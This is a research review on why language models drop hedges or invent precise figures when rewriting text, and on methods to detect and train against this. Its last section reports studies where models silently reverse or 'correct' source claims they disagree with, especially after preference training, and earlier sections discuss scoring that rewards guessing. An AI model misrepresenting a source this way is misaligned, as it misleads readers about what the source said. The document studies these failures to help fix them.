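Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two matching passages. In the first, scientists thought it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT's headline began "Scientists Conclude". In the second, scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination makes autism more likely, and the headline began "Study Suggests Possible Link". When asked directly, ChatGPT agreed with the climate claim and disagreed with the vaccine claim.

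Because two headlines are weak evidence, the study also included an experiment with people and ten models. Each item described what someone believed, such as that Maria thought it "likely" that her flight would land around six. People and models had to estimate the probability Maria had in mind, regardless of their own view. When nobody could check the statement, eight of the ten models answered much as people did.

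The researchers then used easy trivia, with equal numbers of true and false statements. Whether a statement was true should not have affected the numbers, because the question was still about the speaker's opinion. But the six best models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger gap than people showed. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. With another 400 statements, nine of the ten models showed gaps of about 6 to 17 points. All these models are now old.

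In 2026, Belem and colleagues tested whether beliefs also explain changes in certainty when models rewrite text. They asked models how far they supported or opposed each scientific claim, then compared the answers with how the certainty of the claim had changed in the rewrite. They measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, which compares the claims two at a time. A pair agrees if the claim that the model supports more is also the one whose certainty rose more. Ignoring ties,

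τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Knowing what a model believed was almost no help in predicting which claims it would strengthen. The correlation, τ, was about −0.1, which corresponds to 45% of pairs agreeing and 55% disagreeing. If beliefs determined the changes, τ would be close to 1.

Both results can hold because the tasks differ. A model has to produce an estimate to answer with a number, and its own view can influence that estimate. It can paraphrase without an estimate by keeping the source's wording or replacing it with a common phrase.

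The claims differed too. The trivia statements were plainly true or false, while the 2026 test used published scientific findings, most of which a model may find plausible. Suppose a model believes 100 findings about equally and makes them all sound slightly more certain. Its beliefs could have caused every change, but τ would be near zero because the beliefs hardly vary. The 2026 test therefore counts against the idea that beliefs determine which findings a model strengthens, but it can't rule out that a model strengthens findings in general because it believes most of them.

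The evidence that beliefs distort percentages is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause models to drop hedges. A model that converts "sales will probably recover" into a percentage may choose a higher one if other information makes a recovery seem likely, even though the wording is the same.

### Styles learned from text

During pretraining, a model learns how people usually phrase things as well as what they say. Science journalists often leave out hedges, while radiologists have conventions for expressing degrees of doubt. Belem and colleagues suggest that models learn these habits and apply them regardless of the source's wording.

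Some of their results fit this explanation. The models changed the certainty of more sentences when writing news than when paraphrasing. They also changed fewer X-ray sentences than scientific ones, as we would expect if they had learned that radiologists keep hedges in their reports. Li and Liu's financial fine-tuning also shows directly that training examples can teach a model to add figures.

Imitation of journalists doesn't as easily explain why certainty often changed in plain paraphrases, since the prompt for those didn't mention journalism. The models' news versions also changed certainty more often than real news stories did, so imitation of an average journalist can't be the whole explanation.

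Models don't all lean the same way. GPT-5.4, for example, mostly lowered certainty when writing news. If the habit came only from web text that all developers use, their models should be more alike. But developers don't publish full details of their training text, so the difference could still come from pretraining.

Belem and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which would also apply to paraphrasing. A model's training data probably contains many sentences that resemble a given scientific finding, and the model may reuse their wording. The data contains nothing about a particular patient's chest, so the model has less wording to reuse. This would explain why X-ray sentences changed less, but nobody has tested it.

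Shortening a sentence can remove its hedges, but differences in length didn't fully account for the changes. Random word choice doesn't explain them either, because certainty rose even more often at temperature 0, when a model always chooses its most probable token.

Pretraining may also help to explain invented figures. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) told DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model had learned the format of a birthday, which is the same for everyone, but not Kalai's date, which it couldn't work out from any pattern.

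They also derive a lower limit on the rate of such errors, under simplifying assumptions. Even if the training text contains no mistakes, the share of these facts that a model gets wrong just after pretraining should be at least roughly the share that appeared only once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays.

A model that adds a percentage to the sales memo is also guessing at a detail it can't work out. Unlike with the birthday question, though, it could simply copy the word "sharply". The mathematical result doesn't show why a model would add a figure instead.

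### How preference training could remove hedges

The second model that developers train to predict people's choices between answers is called a reward model. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and a standard formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would choose answer A over answer B:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Equal scores give 50%. The developers adjust the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

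Suppose that people choose the answer without a hedge in 55% of pairs that are otherwise equally good. The scores that fit this best differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best strategy multiplies the odds of an unhedged answer by

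e^(0.2/β).

With β = 0.1, the odds that the model doesn't hedge rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that hedged half the time would hedge only about 12% of the time. A slight preference among raters can therefore make the model hedge much less often.

*Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, found that hedges were more common in rejected texts (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%) across four public datasets used to train a reward model. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters seem to have preferred plain statements to either, and deleting a hedge usually leaves a plain statement.

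Hedged answers may have been worse in other ways, so these rates can't show that raters disliked the hedges themselves. To test the wording alone, the researchers gave the reward model a question about a country's capital and only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", with no city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

They also compared three GPT-3 models that had gone through different amounts of training. The base model and the one trained on example answers used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the one with preference training used more emphatic phrases than hedges. Llama 2 showed the same reversal, but that comparison didn't separate the effect of preference training from that of training on example answers. This is the closest anyone has come to comparing hedges before and after preference training, but the task was to answer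 exam questions about which the models were uncertain, rather than to preserve an author's doubt.

Newer reward models still penalize hedges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the reward model from the 2024 study and four more recent ones, including the leader of a public ranking. It compared answers that began "The answer is…" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge, although a sensible reward model would penalize a wrong answer less if it was hedged. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

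The answer stayed the same, so the wording itself must have affected the score. But Fein and colleagues didn't examine whether language models trained with these reward models hedge less.

Some developers use language models instead of people as judges, and these models can have the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models by adding hedges to answers and asking whether the answers were correct. Llama 3 (8B) accepted 95% of one set of correct answers without hedges but only 48% with them. The larger Llama 3 (70B)'s acceptance rate fell only from 95% to 92%. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models that scored job interviews gave confident answers an average of 3.28 and hedged answers 2.61.

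The hedges didn't affect human judges' decisions in the 2024 experiment. This doesn't contradict the evidence from the preference datasets, because the tasks were different. A person can accept that "I'm not sure, but it's 53" is correct and still choose "It's 53" as the better answer.

None of these experiments compared an exact figure with a vague word. Raters may well prefer "23%" to "sharply", since exact figures make advisers seem more confident, but that is only a reasonable guess.

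### Scoring that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Each can answer 60 correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first model responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 10 more right, and scores about 70. It ranks first because the test doesn't deduct points for its roughly 30 wrong answers.

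A guess with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* points on such a test, so even a very poor guess beats "I don't know". A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If each one costs 3 points, a 25% guess is worth

0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points.

The guessing model's score falls to −20, while the cautious model still has 60. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing raises the expected score only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *t*. A penalty of 3 points corresponds to a threshold of 75%.

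The same scoring can reward false precision. If a question asks for a date, "September 30" might earn the point, while "sometime in autumn" probably won't, even if it is true and the model has no more specific information. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the argument and reports an experiment in which four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 4,326 factual questions. The researchers then had each model answer every question twice and withhold its answer if the two disagreed. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

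The experiment shows that common tests favour models that guess. But it didn't compare models trained under different scoring rules, so it doesn't show how much these tests contributed to guessing in current models.

The argument applies only partly to rewriting. A guess about a birthday might be right, but a grader who checked a summary against the memo would never give credit for "75%", so guessing wouldn't raise the model's score.

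Scoring data extraction by exact match, as in the test on French clinical notes, can reward a model for turning a loose phrase into a specific day. A test in which every source contains the requested figure also never rewards a model for entering null. Developers can reverse this incentive by including sources without the figure and marking null as the correct answer.

Rewards for definite answers could explain false precision in summaries and paraphrases only if they create a general habit. A model rewarded for definite answers to thousands of questions may also write more definitely when it paraphrases. This is plausible, but neither version of the argument includes a test of it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedging and the omission of doubtful details.

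### Testing one model after each stage of training

The evidence shows that reward models penalize hedges, that fine-tuning can teach a model to invent figures, and that older models' beliefs distorted the percentages they assigned to other people's words. Failure to recognize hedges isn't the main reason Gemini 2.5 Flash loses them. The evidence doesn't show that preference training, learned style or right-or-wrong scoring makes models drop a source's hedges. Preference training seems the strongest candidate because it is biased against hedges and that bias persists in recent reward models, but Belem and colleagues note that the earlier studies didn't examine rewriting.

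As an easy first test, researchers could give existing reward models a source sentence containing "may" and two paraphrases that differ only in whether they keep the word. If the reward models score the paraphrase that drops "may" higher, preference training could plausibly cause the problem. If they score the one that keeps it higher, their bias against hedged answers probably doesn't extend to rewriting.

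A fuller test would have one model rewrite the same sentences after each stage of training. Some developers of open models publish the weights from several stages, as the Allen Institute for AI does for OLMo. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so every version would need the same few examples of paraphrases in its prompt. Researchers would have to choose the examples carefully, since ones that preserve every hedge could teach the model to do the same.

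If the base model already raises certainty as much as the finished one, the habit comes from pretraining. If the change appears only after preference training, that stage is responsible, though the raters' bias might not be the reason. To test whether it is, researchers could train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one on ordinary choices and one on choices in which hedged and unhedged answers win equally often. They could test the effect of right-or-wrong scoring in a similar way, by training one copy with a penalty for wrong answers and one without.

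The test sentences should include true and false claims with identical hedges, to show whether the model's beliefs matter when they vary widely. They should also include vague phrases such as "several regions" and "fell sharply", because the stage that removes "may" might not be the one that adds "23%".

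## Checking an output for precision its source lacks

Anyone who has the source can check a summary for false precision without knowing why the model added it. The checker splits the summary into claims, finds the source passage behind each one, and compares the two, first on their figures and then on how certain they are. Finally, the checker accepts any converted figures that the source justifies. Programs and language models used as judges can do much of this work, but many existing tools for scoring summaries detect other faults.

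### What common scores miss

Developers often score a summary by how similar it is to its source. BERTScore, for example, turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then measures how well the words of two texts match. "Possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" match closely, even though only the first expresses uncertainty.

Du and colleagues calculated BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, for their clinical summaries and patient rewrites. Without special instructions, the scores were between 82% and 85%, although the models kept the original certainty of fewer than half of the conditions they retained. Rules about hedges raised that share by about 19 points in Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries for clinicians, but its BERTScore rose only from 83.5% to 85.9%. A developer who checked only BERTScore would have missed the changes in certainty and seen little sign that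 the rules reduced them.

Belem and colleagues saw the same weakness in another similarity measure. They had models edit scientific sentences to sound more or less certain, typically by changing two to four words. The typical edited sentence still scored close to 1, the maximum.

Another common method is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. This doesn't require the source, but it fails when the model repeats its mistake. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, usually collected ten answers per question. When a question led to invented content, all its answers had the same meaning 39% of the time on a set of ambiguous questions and 99% of the time on a set of financial summaries.

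A judge model needs the right instructions to compare a summary with its source. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) tells the judge that paraphrasing is acceptable and "only factual content matters". It also forbids unsupported inferences, so a judge could reasonably accept or reject a change from "may cause" to "causes".

### Splitting the output and finding the source of each claim

An invented figure is easy to miss when the rest of an answer is accurate. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for checking answers about financial documents, splits answers into separate claims for this reason. In the sales summary, the checker would examine the 23% fall, the five regions, the 75% chance and the year 2027 separately.

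Splitting an output into separate claims can itself remove a hedge. The prompt in *CREDENCE* (2026) therefore tells the splitting model to keep every number and reporting verb, and never to turn a reported intention into an event. But it also splits "A because B" into A and B, which loses the claim about the cause. Suppose a memo says that sales fell, "possibly because of the strike", and a summary drops "possibly". The memo supports the claims that sales fell and that there was a strike, so a checker that looks only at those two claims will miss the certainty inflation about the cause.

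Splitting an output into claims can also add information. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), earlier methods either ignore ambiguity or assume that a model can always resolve it, and one method has the model do so from its own knowledge. For this check, leaving an ambiguous phrase as written is safer.

The checker then looks for the passage in the source that corresponds to each claim. Du and colleagues searched for the same words, a standardized form of them, or a phrase with the same code in a medical dictionary. Such a dictionary can link "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction", but many subjects don't have a comparable dictionary.

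For whole documents, Belem and colleagues had a judge model find the claims both texts shared and mark any claim without a counterpart "N/A". This stops the judge from treating an invented claim as a change in certainty. A check for false precision needs to review the "N/A" claims separately, because they include inventions such as the twelve struggling stores.

### Comparing the figures

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose an index for invented or altered quantities. A program extracts numbers, percentages, sums of money, dates and measurements from the source and the summary. It labels each with the nearest relevant noun, so that it can tell a $4.2 billion acquisition from $4.2 billion in revenue. It then accepts a figure if any of four kinds of match succeeds:

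| Match | What it accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same value in another format | "2,500" and "2.5K" |
| Tolerance | Values within 5% of each other | "approximately 2.5 million" and "2,487,000" |
| Derived | A value calculated from figures in the source | Quarters of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion, and a half-year of $2.5 billion |
| Temporal | A date worked out from the publication date | "last Tuesday" and a calendar date |

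The tolerance match treats 2,487,000 and "approximately 2.5 million" as equivalent, whichever one appears in the source. A check for false precision should accept a summary that rounds 2,487,000 to "approximately 2.5 million", which is faithful, but reject one that turns "approximately 2.5 million" into 2,487,000, which adds precision.

The labels are also weaker protection than they seem, because the program uses them only to choose between several matching numbers. If the sales memo mentioned five warehouses, the program could count that number as a match for "five regions".

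The index's overall score is hard to interpret. It compares the summary with a reference summary as well as the source, and calculates two factors that represent good use of figures (*g*) and three that represent bad use (*b*). The score is

(e^*g*₁ + e^*g*₂) / (e^*g*₁ + e^*g*₂ + e^*b*₁ + e^*b*₂ + e^*b*₃).

Suppose a source contains two figures and the reference summary uses one of them. By this formula, a new summary scores 0.51 if it gives the same figure as the reference, 0.34 if it gives the source's other figure, and 0.30 if it invents one. The score therefore barely separates a faithful figure from an invented one when the reference omits the faithful figure. Since every factor lies between 0 and 1, no summary can score above 0.64, yet the paper includes an example with a score of 0.95.

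In tests on 16 summarization systems, the index's ranking correlated with people's ratings at 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For individual summaries, the correlation was only 0.08. People gave 82% of the summaries the top mark for consistency with the source, which left little variation for any measure to predict. Even so, the list of unmatched figures is more useful than the score, because a reviewer can look up each one.

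### When the only match is a vague word

Most of the figures in the sales summary correspond only to words in the memo, such as "sharply" or "several". Katwe and colleagues acknowledge that their index can't verify a figure when the source contains only a word like "doubled". If the source contains no figures, their combined score leaves out the quantity index. A summary could then include several invented percentages without losing any points for them.

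A checker can test whether the source's wording specifies a value. "Doubled" supports a rise of 100%, and "a dozen" supports 12. "Rose sharply" specifies no value, so it doesn't support a rise of 23%. A judge model needs this rule in its instructions, because it might otherwise accept any figure that doesn't contradict the source.

### Comparing the certainty

Belem and colleagues' judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compares the two texts without being told which is the original. It writes out its reasoning and then gives one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B".

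Comparing two sentences directly can detect changes in certainty that scoring each one separately misses. An older classifier scored the certainty of one sentence, in which findings "suggested the importance" of liver disease in a muscle disorder, at 0.997 out of 1. When an edit changed the wording to "strongly support the importance", the score rose only to 0.999.

Judge models sometimes favour a text because of its position, so the researchers ask twice, swapping the order the second time. If the two answers agree on which text is more certain but not on how much, the researchers keep the weaker answer. If the answers contradict each other, the researchers count the pair as a tie. Such contradictions occurred for 10–18% of the news rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them.

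The researchers tested an early version of the judge, which had three possible answers instead of five, on pairs with planned differences in certainty. The table shows its verdicts on 100 pairs of each kind.

| Planned change | More certain | Less certain | Tie | Contradictory or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More certain | 91 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Less certain | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 9 | 4 | 62 | 25 |

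The judge rarely missed a real change, but it reported a change in 13 of the 100 pairs that should have been equal. If the judge's final version makes as many false alarms, a model that preserved certainty perfectly would still seem to change it in about 13% of sentences. GPT-5.4 nano's rate of 12.5% for simplified X-ray sentences might then reflect no real change. The false-alarm rate is uncertain, because models wrote the supposedly equal pairs and some may have differed slightly.

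### What weak agreement means for a threshold

Belem and colleagues also compared the final judge with people. They used 240 pairs of texts and 129 annotators, each of whom rated 20 pairs. Agreement was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25. Alpha is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

so the annotators disagreed about 75% as much as they would have by chance.

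The researchers then compared each annotator's ratings with the average of the others' ratings. The correlation was 0.34 for the average annotator and 0.47 for the judge, GPT-5.4 mini. The judge therefore predicts the typical reader's rating better than one randomly chosen person does, but a correlation of 0.47 is far from perfect. Its verdicts are more useful for comparing models over hundreds of sentences than for deciding whether one sentence is acceptable.

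Readers disagree so much that no threshold for an acceptable change will suit all of them. A team that rejects every slight increase in certainty will reject rewrites that many readers consider unchanged, but rejecting only clear increases will let through some that other readers notice. Which threshold to choose depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

An average rating can also hide a split between readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses two numbers to describe the confidence readers perceive in a text, one for the average and one for how closely readers agree. A checker could similarly report that three of ten reviewers found a rewrite clearly more certain, which is more informative than reporting a small average increase.

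### Asking specific questions

A single question about confidence may miss some kinds of change, so a checklist can help. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write 30 questions for judging summaries. Six of them concern certainty. They include whether the summary:

- omits hedges such as "may" or "suggests"
- adds unsupported confidence or precision, with words such as "proves" or "exactly"
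- keeps the source's distinctions between words such as "likely" and "possible"
- turns a hypothesis or preliminary finding into an established fact

A separate list, for answers based on retrieved documents, asks whether an answer is more specific than its evidence warrants.

The judge scores each question from 1 to 10. A small neural network, trained on human verdicts in English, then classifies the summary as faithful or unfaithful based on the average score for each group of questions. On news summaries in eight other languages, this method had an average accuracy of 74.9%, with faithful and unfaithful summaries weighted equally, compared with 72.0% for the best competing method.

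Those results are for faithfulness in general, so they don't show how well the certainty questions detect a lost hedge. Averaging the scores could also hide a lost hedge, because a summary that scores 10 on five questions and 2 on the one about hedges still averages 8.7. The separate answers are more useful for checking false precision. Some questions are about faults and others about strengths, so anyone who averages the scores must first make a high score mean the same thing on every question.

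### Clearing supported conversions

Some figures that fail the comparison will be conversions that the source supports. To clear one, the checker should record the source figures and the calculation.

Without this record, a program may find a calculation that matches an invented figure by chance. The financial articles in Katwe and colleagues' tests contained about 11 figures each. Eleven figures form 55 pairs, and each pair has a sum, a difference, a product and two ratios, for up to 275 results. An invented figure could easily match one of these, even if it comes from a meaningless calculation, such as adding a profit to a number of employees.

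For the sales summary, the completed check would look like this:

| Summary | Memo, dated 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23% fall | "fell sharply" | Unsupported |
| Five regions | "several regions" | Unsupported |
| 75% chance | "probably" | Unsupported |
| 2027 | "next year" | Supported, if the memo means calendar years |

### Measuring how much a range narrows

When a source uses a published scale, a checker can also estimate how much precision an output adds. The following calculation is an illustration and not an established measure. It compares the width of the source's range with the width of the output's range:

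added precision in bits = log₂(source width / output width).

The precision an output adds can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the range. On the US intelligence scale, "likely" covers 55–80%, a range of 25 points. A figure of "73%" covers about one point, from 72.5% to 73.5%. Replacing "likely" with "73%" therefore narrows the range 25-fold, which adds about 4.6 bits (log₂ 25). If the output says "55 to 80%" instead, the range is unchanged and the output adds no precision.

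Round numbers complicate the calculation. If readers take "75%" as rounded to the nearest multiple of five, it covers five percentage points and adds only log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

The measure fails for "possibly" because the word has no agreed range, so the result depends on the range the checker assumes. A model that replaces "possibly" with "15%" adds about 6.6 bits if the word could mean anything from 0 to 100%, 5.3 bits if it means under 40%, and 4.3 bits if it means under 20%.

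The range a word covers can change with context, so an exact figure may fall outside the range the source meant. On the 2015 British intelligence scale, "likely" meant 55–70%, so "73%" would contradict a source using that scale. The formula would still give 3.9 bits of added precision, as if the figure were merely too exact. A checker should therefore confirm that the output falls within the source's range before calculating the added precision.

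The sales memo uses no published scale, so the checker can't apply the measure to "probably". It can still mark "75%" as unsupported, but any count of the bits that figure adds would also be falsely precise.

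## Training models to keep the source's level of vagueness

A checker catches false precision only after a model has written it, and models asked to preserve a source's certainty still change it in many sentences. Training might prevent more of these changes. Researchers have trained models to say how sure they are of their own answers and to make a claim vaguer when it might be wrong, which shows that models can learn to control how much they hedge. But this training rewards a model for matching its own confidence or the truth, while a summary has to match its source's level of vagueness.

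### Teaching a model to state its own confidence

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 in 2022 to add a label to an answer, such as "C: high confidence", indicating how likely the answer was to be correct. That year, Mielke and colleagues trained a separate program to predict whether a model's answer was right, then steered the model to include a suitable hedge.

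Band and colleagues extended the idea to longer texts in 2024. Their standard, linguistic calibration, is met when a text's statements of confidence let readers make calibrated predictions, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues summarize it. If a biography says that a scientist was "probably" born in Vienna, a reader might put 70% on Vienna. Across many such 70% forecasts, about 70% should come true. Band and colleagues first trained a model on example texts that summarized several of its own answers, then used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely.

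Eikema and colleagues wanted hedges to match the model's own uncertainty, whether or not its answers were right. They call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, and it creates training examples in five steps:

1. Ask the model a question and save its answer.
2. Split the answer into separate claims.
3. Compare each claim with the model's other answers to the same question.
4. Choose a hedge that matches how often those answers agree with the claim.
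5. Rewrite the answer with the hedge included.

The confidence in a claim is

1 − (answers that contradict it / answers compared).

If three of nine other answers contradict the claim, the confidence is 0.67. The researchers' table assigns "likely" to values between 0.55 and 0.70, so they call the claim "likely" in the training example. They made such examples from 5,654 trivia questions, each with ten answers, and fine-tuned three models on the examples.

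Each model then received a score for how well the certainty of its wording matched the consistency of its answers. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means no relationship.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and the 13B model's accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points. Replacing the table's hedges with others, such as "maybe" and "good chance", worked just as well. This suggests that a model can learn whichever relationship between evidence and wording its training examples contain, which is encouraging for source-faithful writing.

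The table also assigns "impossible" to any confidence up to 0.1, and the tuned 13B model used that word in about a third of its answers. When a model gives ten different names for a film's director, each name is probably wrong but still possible. The answer "it is impossible that Smith directed the film" would then be a firm claim about Smith based only on the model's lack of knowledge. Choosing the hedges therefore needs as much care as the training.

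### Rewarding an honest percentage

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives them no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence as well and subtracted a Brier score, the squared error used earlier to score forecasts. If *q* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

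*o* − (*q* − *o*)².

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows what it earns for three different statements of confidence.

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Honestly reporting 60% earns the most on average. A model could try to cheat by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated, but it would earn 0. An honest model with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

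Some scoring rules lack this property. If the reward subtracted a logarithmic penalty instead, a model that had a 50% chance of being right and reported 50% confidence would score 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. It would score higher, at 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on questions that each came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third had one and a third had neither. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy averaged 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the Brier term added. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the Brier term.

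These questions resemble summarization more than trivia does, because the model had to notice when the text lacked the answer. But the reward still depended on whether the answer was correct. Suppose a paragraph says a poet was "possibly" born in 1850 and the answer key lists 1850. A model that answers "1850" with 100% confidence earns the full reward, even though the paragraph's author was unsure.

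### Making a claim vaguer until it is reliable

A model that is unsure can also give a less specific answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, gives the example of a model that isn't sure which US city is the largest. Instead of "possibly Los Angeles", it can say "a coastal city", which also covers New York.

In one method, researchers ask the model the same question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing. They start with the most common answer, add similar ones step by step, and have another model write a claim that covers each growing group. They then use questions with known answers to work out how vague the claims must be to reach a chosen level of accuracy.

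The most common answer for the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman was Kyiv, which was wrong. The next claim, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. Only "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was vague enough to be right. Accuracy rose steadily as the claims became vaguer, but vaguer claims were also less informative.

Because the full procedure takes a lot of computation, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 (8B) on 3,770 of the rewrites. A user could then ask for a claim at one of four levels, from "guess" to "certain". On claims from biographies, the tuned versions followed the requested level better than the original model, which often ignored it.

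This is the closest existing work to training a model to control how exact it is. However, the model learns to choose a level that makes the claim true, rather than the level the source used. Given a memo that says sales fell 23%, a model trained this way might write "sales fell considerably" because it couldn't verify the figure. That summary would be safe, but it would discard a number the memo's author had committed to.

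### Whether models use hedges consistently

Without special training, models' hedges are a poor guide to their confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence conveyed by models' wording with how often their answers were right. On a set of hard factual questions, the average gap for GPT-5 mini was 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the model to hedge when unsure reduced the gap to 0.34. The paper also reports improvements from fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Qwen model.

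A model might still use hedges in its own consistent way, such as saying "perhaps" whenever it was 80% sure, and people could learn to read it accordingly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences where it appeared, again judging confidence by how often the model gave the same answer.

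Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the model's confidence fairly well, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different set, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who had learned how much confidence "probably" indicated in GPT-5's answers on one subject could therefore badly misjudge it on another.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across subjects, but much of this consistency came from treating "no hedge" as a separate category. When Liu and Cohan removed that category, the average rank correlation for Qwen3 (32B) fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The model could distinguish hedged sentences from unhedged ones, but it didn't reliably use one hedge for higher confidence than another.

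Expressing uncertainty is easier for a model when it summarizes a source than when it answers a question, because it can usually keep the source's word, such as "probably", instead of judging its own confidence and finding a word for it. Summarizing is harder when the model has to change the wording, as when it rewrites a radiologist's "cannot exclude" for a patient.

### When the source and the model disagree

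Suppose a historian asks a model to summarize a 1955 health report that says smoking "may cause" lung cancer. The model is certain that it does. If the model writes "smoking causes lung cancer", the sentence is true and matches the model's confidence, so it would score well under every reward described so far. But the historian would wrongly conclude that the report presented the question as settled.

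A model can also make a claim vaguer than it was in the source. Suppose a council announces in a press release that a bridge "will open in May". A model trained to express its own confidence might write "may open in May" if its confidence in the claim is low. Readers would then think that the council had hedged.

A summary can convey both the source's level of certainty and the model's own if it keeps them distinct, as in "The report says that smoking may cause lung cancer. Later research has established that it does." This takes more space, so it makes sense only where the difference matters to the reader.

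*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard. It counts a summary as faithful if the summary reports the source's claim at its original strength, even if a clearly separate disclaimer follows. It doesn't accept a summary that weakens "confirmed" to "claims" or quietly corrects the source.

They wrote 940 pairs of documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were alike except that one made a claim models generally accept and the other made a conflicting one. The researchers calculated

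faithfulness gap = share of accepted claims reported faithfully − share of conflicting claims reported faithfully.

A model that ignored its own beliefs would have a gap of zero. When models only had to summarize the documents, every gap was positive, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported only 66.7% of the conflicting documents faithfully. Belem and colleagues found almost no link between a model's beliefs and its changes in certainty. However, they used published findings, while many of these documents contradicted firm beliefs.

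Zahraei and colleagues also tested some models after successive stages of training. The gap for Tülu 3 (70B) was 4.2 points after training on example answers and 31.2 after direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. On documents about sensitive subjects such as health misinformation, the share of summaries that silently reversed the source's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Visible hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

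The researchers suggest that the model learned from the preference data to avoid repeating harmful claims and applied this lesson too widely. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO still added 11.5 points to the gap in a training run without safety examples. Some of these documents contained dangerous falsehoods, so a warning would often be appropriate, but the model was wrong to change what the documents said without telling the reader.

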